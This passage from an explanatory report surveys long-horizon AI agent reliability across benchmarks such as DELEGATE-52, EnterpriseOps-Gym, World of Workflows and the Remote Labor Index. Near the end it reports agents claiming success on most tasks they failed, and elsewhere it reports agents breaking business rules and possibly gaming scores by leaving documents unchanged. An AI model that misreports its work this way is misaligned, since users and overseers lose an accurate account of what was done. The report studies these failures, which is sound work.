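To separate the effect of errors from that of length, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so starting from a wrong total didn't count against it. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost as accurate on turn 100 as at the start. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and they found that larger models were just as prone to it.

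Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, so if the text already contains many mistakes, another mistake is likely.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. Even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

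Later work on newer models suggests the cure is less complete than it seemed. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models by giving them hard problems along with one or two wrong solutions, which they were told to check before writing their own. Scores typically dropped by 10 to 20%. On one set of competition problems, the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% with a single wrong draft. Leading models lost much less. GPT-5 fell from 91.1% to 84.8% on one set and hardly changed on two others, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed within about four points on all four sets. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect.

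The two findings are compatible. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why wrong ones did no harm. A wrong solution to the problem a model is still working on is harder to ignore. Business agents often face this difficulty, because they need their earlier findings for the next step.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the harm from failed actions comes from the errors and how much from the extra text. They paused the small model Qwen3 8B partway through simulated household chores and inserted failed actions into its history, none of which had changed anything in the simulated house. Three failed actions lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points. Three harmless turns of the same length lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9 points, so about two thirds of the loss came from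 the added text alone.

The raw figures from ordinary runs show a much larger difference. Success was 40.1% in runs with no failed actions and 6.7% where failures filled at least 40% of the history. But harder chores lead to both more failed actions and less success, so most of that gap may not come from what the model reads in its history.

### Comparing the remedies

Willette and colleagues recommend labeling items, saving output in chunks and dividing work into small, simple units. They tested only the labels, which clearly helped. Labels add a few tokens per record and don't make the records any easier to process. Somebody also has to assign them, which is simple for a supplier list but harder for the obligations scattered through a contract.

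The results at different lengths suggest roughly how much splitting the input into smaller chunks could help. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.6% of records wrong in the longest documents and 9.1% in the shortest. If those rates carried over to the supplier list, splitting it into short batches would cut wrong records from 446 to 91. Most companies would still find 91 unacceptable, but a person or program could recheck one batch without redoing the rest.

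Chunks lose whatever connects one part of the list to another. A model that sees 30 suppliers at a time can't notice that supplier 12 and supplier 840 are the same firm. If each batch needs the same dictionary or policy, the company also pays for it again every time. (Giving the batches to several agents has the same drawback and adds the work of coordinating them.)

A related method is to keep only the most recent turns in the context. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B lasted longer the fewer turns they kept. This method suits the running-total task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. In the supplier job, an agent that had dropped its first emails would no longer have the agreed payment terms.

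An agent can save finished work or notes in a file and resume from there after a failure. Anthropic found that access to such files improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. This suggests that newer models make better use of notes, although Anthropic does not give the underlying scores.

A checkpoint saves mistakes along with correct results. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes an agent that kept adding to its own store of records and later relied on them. Nobody was attacking the agent, and it honestly recorded what it had read, yet the share of false records reached 99%. The store never deleted anything, so this is close to a worst case. The finding is a good reason to check a result before saving it, when checking takes little effort.

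Compaction, or shortening a model's history, removes both excess text and old errors, so the experiments above suggest it should help. In *The Cost of Failure*, deleting one failed turn raised success by 2 to 2.5 points. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) argues that a model should compact its context before its accuracy starts to fall, because otherwise an already unreliable model writes the summary that all later work depends on.

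However, deleting an error from an agent's history leaves it in the finance system. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using tasks such as filling in a weekly plan. They froze 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, altered the histories, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from them. They measured the share of the next few entries that ended up correct.

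| What the history contained | Score |
|---|---|
| The original error | 50% |
| A false record that the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |
| The error and a note with no useful information | 51% |
| The error and a truthful note with the correct value | 66% |

The false record did harm even though it contained the right answer, perhaps because it made that entry look finished. A summary that lists the bank account as entered while the system holds the wrong number could mislead an agent in the same way. The truthful note also differed from the false record by appearing as a message from the user, so truthfulness may not explain the whole gap. Many runs also used up their limit of 24 steps.

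Such mismatches are common. In the runs that the examples came from, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, but in 393 of these, more than a third, the plan contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as set. An agent that compacts its history should therefore keep a plain record of known errors and check the current state of the system, at least for important entries.

Instead of reading 1,000 records itself, a model can write a short program to process them. A program can do the sums, sorting and lookups in the long-transduction test perfectly at any length, and it can count just as reliably. Neither Willette and colleagues nor Sinha and colleagues let their models run code, so their experiments don't measure how well models write and use such programs in practice.

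A program only handles what its author can specify. It can find every contract containing the word "liability", but it will miss a clause that limits liability in other words, and the model may never detect the omission. Sinha and colleagues add that repeatedly choosing the right tool is itself a long task. But code looks like the strongest remedy for the parts of a job with exact rules, because one correct program replaces thousands of steps where the model could make a mistake. The model can then read only the records that need judgment.

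Asking the model to check itself helps less. Sinha and colleagues had models verify the total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped the Gemma 3 models early on, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

### What a longer window buys

A longer context window keeps more of a job's material available and delays compaction, which can produce a misleading summary. Leading models now make good use of a million tokens when the answer to a question is found in a few places.

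Models' ability to process all of a long input has grown much more slowly than their context windows. Dai and Fan compared models by year of release and found that the median context window had grown about 80-fold, while the median length at which models lost count had grown 1.6-fold.

Long chains of dependent steps remain a separate problem. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on one type of task fell to about a fifth of its initial level when a chain of events grew to 13 steps. The same model's score fell much less in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness. If a company's agent can already fit all its documents in the context window, improving the harness may therefore help more than buying a longer window.

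## Twenty rounds of document editing: DELEGATE-52

Even a short document can deteriorate if a model edits it many times. Suppose the manufacturer keeps its supplier list in one file and asks an AI system for a change every week, such as sorting it by country or splitting it by department. After 20 changes, the rest of the list should still be correct. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this kind of work with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 professional fields. After 20 edits, the three best models had damaged an average of about 25% of a document's content.

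### How the test works

The documents are real files found online, in the plain-text formats each profession uses. They include accounting ledgers, film subtitles, recipes and descriptions of crystals. Each is 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, or a few pages. The benchmark has 310 work environments, about six per field. Each environment has a document, five to ten editing tasks, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, which are related files the tasks don't require.

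Checking an edited document normally takes a person or a correct version to compare it with. DELEGATE-52 needs neither because it pairs every edit with its reverse. In one task, the model splits the ledger of Hack Club, a nonprofit, into files by expense category. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so a program can measure the damage by comparing the merged ledger with the original.

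This pair of edits is a round trip. The test chains ten round trips, for a total of 20 edits, and each starts from the previous one's output. After splitting and merging the Hack Club ledger, the model might convert it to euros and back, then to another accounting program's format and back. Most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so some tasks repeat.

Each field has its own scoring program, which breaks the document into parts and compares them with those of the original. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect. The researchers also made sure that losing a given share of a document's parts lowers the score by at least that share. If the merge left out a file with 15 of a ledger's 100 entries, the ledger would score at most 85%. The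 model isn't given the original again, so it couldn't restore the missing entries in later rounds.

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits.

A model could score well without doing the task by returning the document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits, and it labeled 94% of them full or partial attempts at the task. About one edit in six was partial. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high. The scores also measure only whether the content survived, so a clumsy edit that is easy to undo can score well.

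### Results by model and field

The researchers tested 19 models. The last column of this table gives the share of runs in which the score fell by 10 points or more in at least one round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
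| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% |

The 25% figure is the average loss of the first three models. Across all 19, the average was 50%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20, so a buyer could not have told from a brief trial which was better.

Python code was the only field in which most models were ready, with 17 of the 19 reaching 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 fields, the most of any model. The final score was 80% or lower in more than 80% of the combinations of model and field.

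Business records were among the harder documents to edit. After a single round trip, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3% on science and engineering documents but 91.5% on structured records, the category that includes accounting ledgers. It scored lowest on everyday documents, at 89.9%. Models generally did better on repetitive, densely formatted files than on ordinary prose.

### A few large losses

In individual runs, models preserved the document almost perfectly in many rounds, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. Depending on the model, these large losses caused between 81% and 97% of all the damage. The average scores fall smoothly, which makes the damage look gradual. Commenters in the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate* compared the effect to repeatedly saving a JPEG image.

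Large losses lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by an average of 19.2 points per run. Only 38% of runs had any, so the affected runs lost an average of about 50 points to them. All the smaller losses together came to only 3 points per run. A company using this model would therefore find most of its documents nearly intact and a minority badly damaged.

The risk of a first large loss also fell as the runs went on. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one in 6.5% of first round trips. At that rate, 49% of its runs would have had one by the tenth round trip, but only 38% did. Ord found the same pattern in METR's tasks.

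This is partly because editing tasks repeat. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 87% after repeating the same round trip ten times, but 67% when the tasks varied. The JPEG comparison is misleading here, because most of the harm came from new kinds of edits rather than from repetition. A company that makes the same change every week may do better than the headline figures suggest. But repetition still does some harm. When the researchers extended the varied runs to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7% and was still falling slowly.

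Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly altered it. Deletions accounted for 70 to 73% of the damage done by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22 to 27% of the damage done by the two Claude models. Altered content is harder to notice because the ledger stays about the same length and every entry looks plausible.

Scores fell further on longer documents. In five fields, the researchers tested GPT-5.4 on several sizes of the same document, without distractors. After 20 edits, the 1,000-token versions scored 91.4% and the 10,000-token versions 59.9%, although even the longer ones would fill only about 1% of a million-token window. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. That is a fivefold increase over ten times as many round trips, which is slower than steady accumulation, although Laban and colleagues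 describe it as a snowball effect.

Distractor files did little harm at first. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. Giving a model only the files it needs is therefore worthwhile, even if a short test shows no benefit.

### Why tools didn't help

In the main test, models had no tools. They received all the files as text and wrote out complete new versions, so they could make mistakes even in lines that the task didn't affect. Tools should reduce this risk by letting a model edit only the relevant lines or write a program to edit them.

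The researchers gave four OpenAI models a simple harness that let them read, write and delete files and run Python code. All four did worse with the harness, by an average of 6 percentage points after 20 edits, ranging from about 3 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to 9 for GPT-4.1. This happened even though the harness let them ignore the distractors, and they opened at most about a fifth of them.

One likely reason is that working through tools made the models read two to five times as much text. They also often used the tools to write out whole files, as they had done before. GPT-4.1 did this in 75% of tasks and relied on code in 10%, while GPT-5.4 did it in 49% and relied on code in 45%.

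Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected on Hacker News that reading a file and writing it out again is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Modern coding agents have a command that replaces one passage and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. Models could have done the same in Python, but the instructions let them choose their method. Willison was confident that an experienced engineer could get better results by improving the harness.

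This is a strong objection to the claim that tools don't help, and Microsoft Research largely accepts it in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026). The notes describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and warn against treating the simple harness as representative of commercial systems, which can use checks and specialized tools to reduce the damage. The notes give no measurements of that reduction.

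Later work suggests that the type of editing tool matters a great deal. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) studied changes to configuration files. Leading models rewrote whole files faithfully most of the time, but models at every level were unreliable at writing diffs, which are lists of the lines to remove and add. The best method was to have the model name a setting and its new value, and let an ordinary program make the change. This would suit a task like updating the bank account number in a supplier record. The method doesn't yet cover structural changes, such as adding a new block, and it can't check whether the model chose the right value.

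A good tool also has to suit the model. Willison (2026), in *4th July 2026*, relays a report that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 misused the editing tool in a harness other than Claude Code, while older Claude models did not. The suggested explanation is that Anthropic trained the newer models on Claude Code's editing tool. A company should therefore test a model in the harness it plans to use.

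Even a better command for replacing text would solve only part of the problem in DELEGATE-52, because the benchmark deliberately uses edits that rework much of a document and leaves out those that a short program could do trivially. Splitting the Hack Club ledger, for example, requires deciding which category each expense belongs to. A harness could have the model make those decisions and a program move the entries, so that the model never retypes an amount, but the paper did not test this. *DocOps* (2026), which tested agents in several harnesses on documents in their original file formats, also found that performance fell substantially when tasks required tracking more steps and preserving the document's structure, so the difficulty is not limited to Microsoft's harness.

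### Backups, checks and newer models

A company would normally keep old versions of an important file, but the models in the test never saw the original again. Several Hacker News commenters recommended comparing each new version with the last. This works well when an edit should have changed three lines and the comparison shows that 40 changed. It is less useful after a ledger has been split into ten files, because almost everything has moved.

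Old versions also help only if somebody notices the damage. Danjou, in *the hidden corruption tax of ai delegation*, argues that programmers already have the remedy in linters, which automatically check code for common faults. Many businesses could write similar checks for their records. For example, splitting a ledger shouldn't change the number of entries or their total, and a program can compare both before and after the split. This check would catch a missing file, but not two expenses in the wrong categories.

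Because most of the damage comes from a few large failures, even crude checks could prevent much of it. GPT-5.4 lost 32.7 points per run, not counting rounds in which its score rose, and 26.4 of those points came from large losses. At best, if checks caught every large loss and the model then redid the edit correctly, the loss would fall to 6.3 points. Another model probably could not provide these checks by itself. When GPT-5.4 rated how well documents had been preserved, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the benchmark's scores on the harder cases.

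The study has no human baseline, as a Hacker News commenter pointed out. Another commenter argued that people would do even worse if they had to reproduce a whole document from memory for every edit. That may be true, but a clerk would copy the file and change the relevant lines.

Developers have since released successors to all three leading models, so the 25% figure describes early 2026. Scores had been rising quickly until then, from 14.7% after 20 edits for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5% for the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4. To finish at 98% and count as ready, though, a model can lose only 0.2% of its remaining score per round trip, a tenth of the roughly 2.1% that Gemini 3.1 Pro lost on average.

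A company can run the same kind of test on its own files. For example, it could have a new model split a copy of the supplier list by department, then merge the resulting files in a fresh session. Any difference between the merged list and the original is an error, and a program can find it by comparing the two, without a correct version of the split files.

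## Workflows in simulated company software: EnterpriseOps-Gym and World of Workflows

Mistakes in company software are harder to contain than damage to a single file, because one action can change several linked records. For example, an agent that closes the wrong supplier's record might also cancel that supplier's open orders. Two benchmarks from early 2026 test agents in this kind of software. EnterpriseOps-Gym tests whether agents can complete tasks while following written rules, and World of Workflows tests what happens when the software reacts in ways they can't see.

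Earlier tests covered other parts of office work. TheAgentCompany (2024) had agents do jobs at a simulated software startup, while CRMArena-Pro (2025) let agents search sales and customer records but not change them.

### How EnterpriseOps-Gym works

*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company with 164 database tables and 512 tools. Most of the researchers work at ServiceNow, which sells workflow software. More than 160 contributors, including specialists in each field, built the software and wrote 1,150 tasks. The tasks fall into eight areas: customer service, human resources (HR), IT support, email, calendars, team chat, file storage, and a combination of these. The specialists' solutions take nine steps on average and 34 at most.

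Each run starts with a fresh copy of the database. When the agent stops, database queries written by the task's author check the final state to see whether the agent reached the goal, kept the records consistent, followed the rules and left everything else alone. A task has 5.3 such conditions on average, and the agent must meet all of them. It can take any steps that lead to the right result.

Checking the final state catches errors that don't show in an agent's reply. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a Salesforce test of customer service and sales work, gives the example of an agent that put a $15.50 purchase through twice. Its reply and its list of actions both looked fine, but the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

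However, this method can miss errors that its checks don't cover. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), an independent run of the benchmark, describes an audit preparation task in which the agent has to put four documents in a folder, share the folder with two auditors, mark two IT incidents as resolved and delete an old budget report. The five checks cover the incidents, the folder, the number of files and the auditors' access. By that description, an agent could pass even if the documents contained the wrong revenue figures and the old report hadn't been deleted.

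### One task, step by step

Karen Watkins, an administrator, tells the agent that James Hill's problem with his HR portal account is over. She asks it to wrap up his case and get his feedback by adding a survey about technical issues "using the first task".

The HR rules let ordinary employees see only their own data. HR specialists can work on cases, but only managers and administrators can approve requests. A case can't close while it has active mandatory tasks. The agent may not invent record numbers or ask the user for clarification.

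Hill's case is waiting for approval and has two active tasks. The expert's solution is:

1. Look up Hill, his case, its two tasks and the right survey.
2. Deactivate both tasks.
3. Approve the request and close the case.
4. Create the survey, link it to the first task and assign it to Hill.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked everything up correctly and created the survey. But it read "using the first task" as an instruction to turn that task into a survey, so it changed the task's type and left it active. It never closed the case, and instead reported that Hill could fill in the survey as part of the wrap-up. It passed one of three checks.

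The request's wording partly explains the failure. "Wrap up" doesn't clearly tell the agent to approve anything, and a careful colleague might ask Karen first, but the rules forbid asking. Some of the benchmark's failures may therefore come from reasonable readings of a vague request.

Other errors are harder to excuse. In an IT task, two incidents at different companies had the same number. The agent linked a help article to the first one it found, although that incident's status, description and assigned employee were all wrong. In a customer-service task, an agent passed four of five checks but missed a rule that a case becomes "pending" once it has a help article. Because grading was all-or-nothing, it got no credit for the four checks it passed.

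### Scores by area and length

Malay and colleagues tested 14 models and averaged three runs of each. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, completing 37.4% of tasks.

| Area | Average steps | Claude Opus 4.5 | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 6.2 | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| File storage | 8.7 | 49.5% | 52.1% |
| Team chat | 9.4 | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| Calendar | 7.0 | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Customer service | 12.1 | 34.2% | 36.4% |
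| HR | 10.5 | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Combined areas | 7.8 | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| IT support | 9.0 | 23.8% | 28.5% |

Closed models' average success rate fell as tasks grew longer, from about 35% on four-step tasks to just under 20% on 16-step tasks. If every step carried the same risk of failure, the rate would have fallen much faster, from 35% to 1.5%. As with METR's tasks, a likely reason for the slower decline is that some tasks are far harder than others of the same length.

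Task length also explains little of the difference in scores between areas. IT tasks take slightly fewer steps than team-chat tasks, yet the best score on them is only a little over half as high. Strict procedures seem to matter more. In IT support, agents passed 54% of the checks on the task's goal but only 30% of those on permissions and procedures. The gaps in customer service and HR were smaller but in the same direction.

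### What a human-written plan changes

For each task, an expert also wrote a plan in plain language. Malay and colleagues gave these plans to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the three areas with the strictest rules and compared them with plans the model wrote itself.

| Setup | Customer service | IT support | HR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 16.7% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| Model's own plan | 27.4% | 22.2% | 30.4% |
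| Model's own plan, split among helper agents | 16.2% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Human-written plan | 55.7% | 33.3% | 56.5% |

Human-written plans also helped Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Its score in customer service rose from 3.8% to 37.2%, above the 34.2% that Claude Opus 4.5 achieved without a plan. Splitting the work among helper agents eliminated the benefit of planning in customer service and HR and about half of it in IT support, probably because later steps depended on changes made in earlier ones.

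Malay and colleagues conclude that agents struggle with planning rather than with using tools. As evidence, they found that giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 15 unnecessary tools did no harm. But an expert's plan applies the company's rules to the request as well as ordering the steps, so a plan for Hill's case would include the decision to approve and close it. Part of the gain from an expert's plan therefore comes from the agent learning what the task's author meant.

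Hints had an even larger effect in *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), which tests work across 47 simulated apps, such as email, spreadsheets and customer databases. The best model scored 9.9% in April. Even small models scored around 80 to 100% when told which functions to call, but not which values to enter. For a process that a company repeats every week, writing down the procedure could help more than switching to a better model.

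### Requests that agents should refuse

Thirty of the tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym are impossible. The agent may lack a necessary tool, a rule may forbid the request, or the person involved may no longer have an active account. To pass, the agent has to decline and leave no unwanted changes.

GPT-5.2 with little reasoning was the best at refusing, with a score of 53.9%, but it completed only 21.9% of tasks overall. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50% at refusing, though small differences between models mean little with only 30 tasks. Because scoring is based on the database, a model that gives up easily may do well here for the wrong reason.

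Agents can obey a prohibition and still fail to finish the permitted work. In CRM-Agent-Bench, where some tasks explicitly forbid certain actions or changes, agents obeyed the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs. They fully completed 66.8% of these tasks, compared with 82.1% of tasks without prohibitions.

### Side effects that agents can't see

EnterpriseOps-Gym mostly gives agents the rules. Company software also has rules that run in the background. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how these rules affect an agent's work, using a practice version of ServiceNow's real software with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows.

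One workflow lowers an employee's security clearance by one level if the employee has more than three assets, such as laptops. Another removes any asset that requires a higher clearance than the employee has. Suppose an agent assigns a fourth laptop to an employee with level 3 clearance, and all four laptops require level 3. The tool returns a success message, but in the background the employee's clearance drops to level 2 and the software takes away all four laptops. If the agent then assigns the employee a fifth laptop of the same kind, it breaks the company's rule against giving assets to people without the necessary clearance.

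The researchers wrote 50 tasks that take an average of 13 steps. Each task lists the actions and rules but does not describe the background workflows. The agents did the tasks once with ordinary tool replies and once with a log that also showed the database changes after each action, including those made by workflows. The log left out purely technical tables, but it could still be long. In one example, one update to an IT incident led to 88 changes in four tables.

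| Model | Goal reached: replies only | Goal reached: with log | Goal reached, no rule broken: replies only | Goal reached, no rule broken: with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% |

With ordinary replies, almost every agent that reached its goal also broke a rule. The log helped every model. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 29 tasks but broke a rule in 14 of them, so it completed 15 tasks fully correctly, up from two with ordinary replies. Its cost per task doubled, from $1.79 to $3.60.

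These figures don't show how often hidden rules cause trouble in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks to trigger them. The 50 tasks are also variations on only ten situations.

In most of the remaining failures, agents lost track of the current state of users and incidents as changes accumulated. Sometimes a workflow undid a step an agent had finished, and the agent kept treating it as done. Agents rarely tried to reverse a violation. Some tasks were impossible without breaking a rule. The instructions asked agents to report such tasks, but no model recognized any of them.

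A full log is often unavailable because it is slow, expensive or open only to staff with special access. An agent could instead read the background rules before it acts. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which database fields an action would change. They scored the overlap between the predicted and actual changes, with 100% meaning a perfect match. Four leading models scored about 10% without the rules and still only about 40% with them.

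### Later scores

Progress since March has been uneven. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis ran 1,117 of the EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks in its own harness, and Claude Fable 5 came first, completing 51% of them. It passed 79% of the individual checks, of which there were about five per task. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed only around 30% of the tasks, so its errors were concentrated in certain tasks. HR and IT support were still the hardest areas.

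Five months later, the top score had hardly changed. As of early December, Claude Fable 5 is still first on Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* with 51.1%, ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash with 50.4%. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra isn't in the top three. Vague requests like "wrap up" may be lowering scores, but finding out would require reviewing the failed tasks.

Scores on AutomationBench rose much faster, from 9.9% in April to more than 50% in November. On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the best result in each area ranges from 43% in HR to 68% in marketing and operations. These scores count a task as completed only if every check passes.

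Artificial Analysis also scores the same test by the share of goals an agent achieves without breaking a rule. Its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports a best score of 48.6% in July. Its *AutomationBench-AA* reports a best score of 79.3% by late November, from a version of Gemini 4 that achieved 94% of the goals if broken rules are ignored. Rule-breaking therefore accounts for about 15 of the 21 points that model lost. Leading models now achieve nearly all the goals and lose points mainly by breaking rules.

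Agents often report success on tasks they have failed. In April, Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 72% of the AutomationBench tasks it failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 91%. A typical mistake was to process some items on a list and then report the whole list as finished. A company therefore needs to check the actual records, as the benchmark does, rather than rely on the agent's report.

CRM-Agent-Bench, from December, has the highest scores, from 64% to 84% across 16 systems. In its test of repeated success, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three rounds and succeeded all three times on 78.2% of tasks (its pass^3). If every task had been equally hard, its pass^3 would have been about 63%. Most of the model's failures came from the same tasks each time.

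### What the simulations leave out

EnterpriseOps-Gym uses databases that were checked for gaps and contradictions, and it gives agents only the tools each task requires. Real records are messier, and AutomationBench deliberately includes some of that mess. In one task, three customers have names beginning with "Meridian", a spreadsheet lists an outdated exchange rate, and the rule about whom to notify is in an old email. But there is always one right answer, whereas in a real company the newest entry in a spreadsheet may be wrong without anyone knowing.

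Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, tested agents in a pharmaceutical company that they reconstructed from a real firm's records. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when they received only the files an expert had picked for the task, typically nine, and 68.0% when they received all the files the employee could see, which numbered in the hundreds. When agents found the evidence they needed, they did about equally well in both conditions, so the extra files mainly made that evidence harder to find. The study had only eight tasks, but it suggests that tests with hand-picked files somewhat overstate agents' abilities.

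Unwritten rules are harder to simulate. The background rules in World of Workflows are hidden from the agent, but they exist in the software, where an agent with the right access could read them. If the manufacturer's clerks know not to activate new suppliers while the accountants are closing the books, but nobody has recorded this rule, an agent can learn it only from a person or from past cases.

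In other ways, the tests are harder than everyday work. EnterpriseOps-Gym discarded tasks that were trivial for leading models, and Shepard and Salimans made their tasks harder if models solved them too easily. On a separate set of simple tasks with clear instructions, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that an agent would fail at half of a company's routine work.

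The tests are both harder and easier because they don't involve other people. Agents in AutomationBench can't ask anyone a question, even when a short message to Karen would have settled what she meant by "wrap up". But agents in these tests never have to wait. In CRM-Agent-Bench, a simulated customer answers at once, and each run lasts at most 20 minutes. In practice, the manufacturer's finance director might take three days to approve a contract, and the supplier might send a new bank account number in the meantime. An agent that resumed work without checking for new emails would then activate the supplier with the old number.

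## Whole projects compared with professionals' work: the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents

Each task in the simulated companies had one correct final state, so a program could check an agent's work. A floor plan, a market study or a contract review has no single correct version, and its value depends on whether somebody would pay for it. Some benchmarks therefore compare an agent's work with a professional's. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, the best agent's work was good enough in one project out of 40 in October 2025 and about two out of five by November 2026.

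### Where the projects come from and who judges them

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. They bought samples of the freelancers' past projects for an average of $41 each. After adding a few dozen projects from other sources and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240.

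The projects include product models, building plans, animated advertisements, games and data analyses. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 29 hours. The median price was $200 and the average was $633.

In one project, a client wants a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. The agent receives the client's brief, a photo of the old ring with its measurements, and a list of the file formats that the judges can open. It must deliver a 3D model and realistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold, and it can't ask the client anything.

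Three people then compare the agent's files with the professional's and rate them on a three-point scale:

1. A reasonable client would not accept the agent's work.
2. The client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the professional's work.
3. The client would accept it, and it is better than the professional's work.

The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. The researchers had also tried a detailed checklist for each project, but some work could satisfy it and still look unprofessional.

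The Remote Labor Index probably sets a higher standard than a second freelancer's work would. The freelancers chose which past projects to sell, so they may have picked their better ones, and nobody measured how often another professional given the same brief would match their work.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
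| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the November scores from Anthropic. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects. The one-project difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is too small to be meaningful, but Claude Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance.

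Part of the early rise came from a better setup for the agents. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original agents could spend at most $30 per project. By July, the limit was $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a graphics processor when they needed one. A second agent also reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first revised its work until the reviewer accepted it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found this useful because agents rarely critically review their own work, though it doesn't say how many points the second agent's reviews added.

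The projects that passed at launch were mostly in sound, images, writing and code. Agents separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed logos, wrote reports and built interactive charts. These were also the cheaper jobs. Manus's six successes were worth $1,720 in total, an average of $287, which is less than half the average project price.

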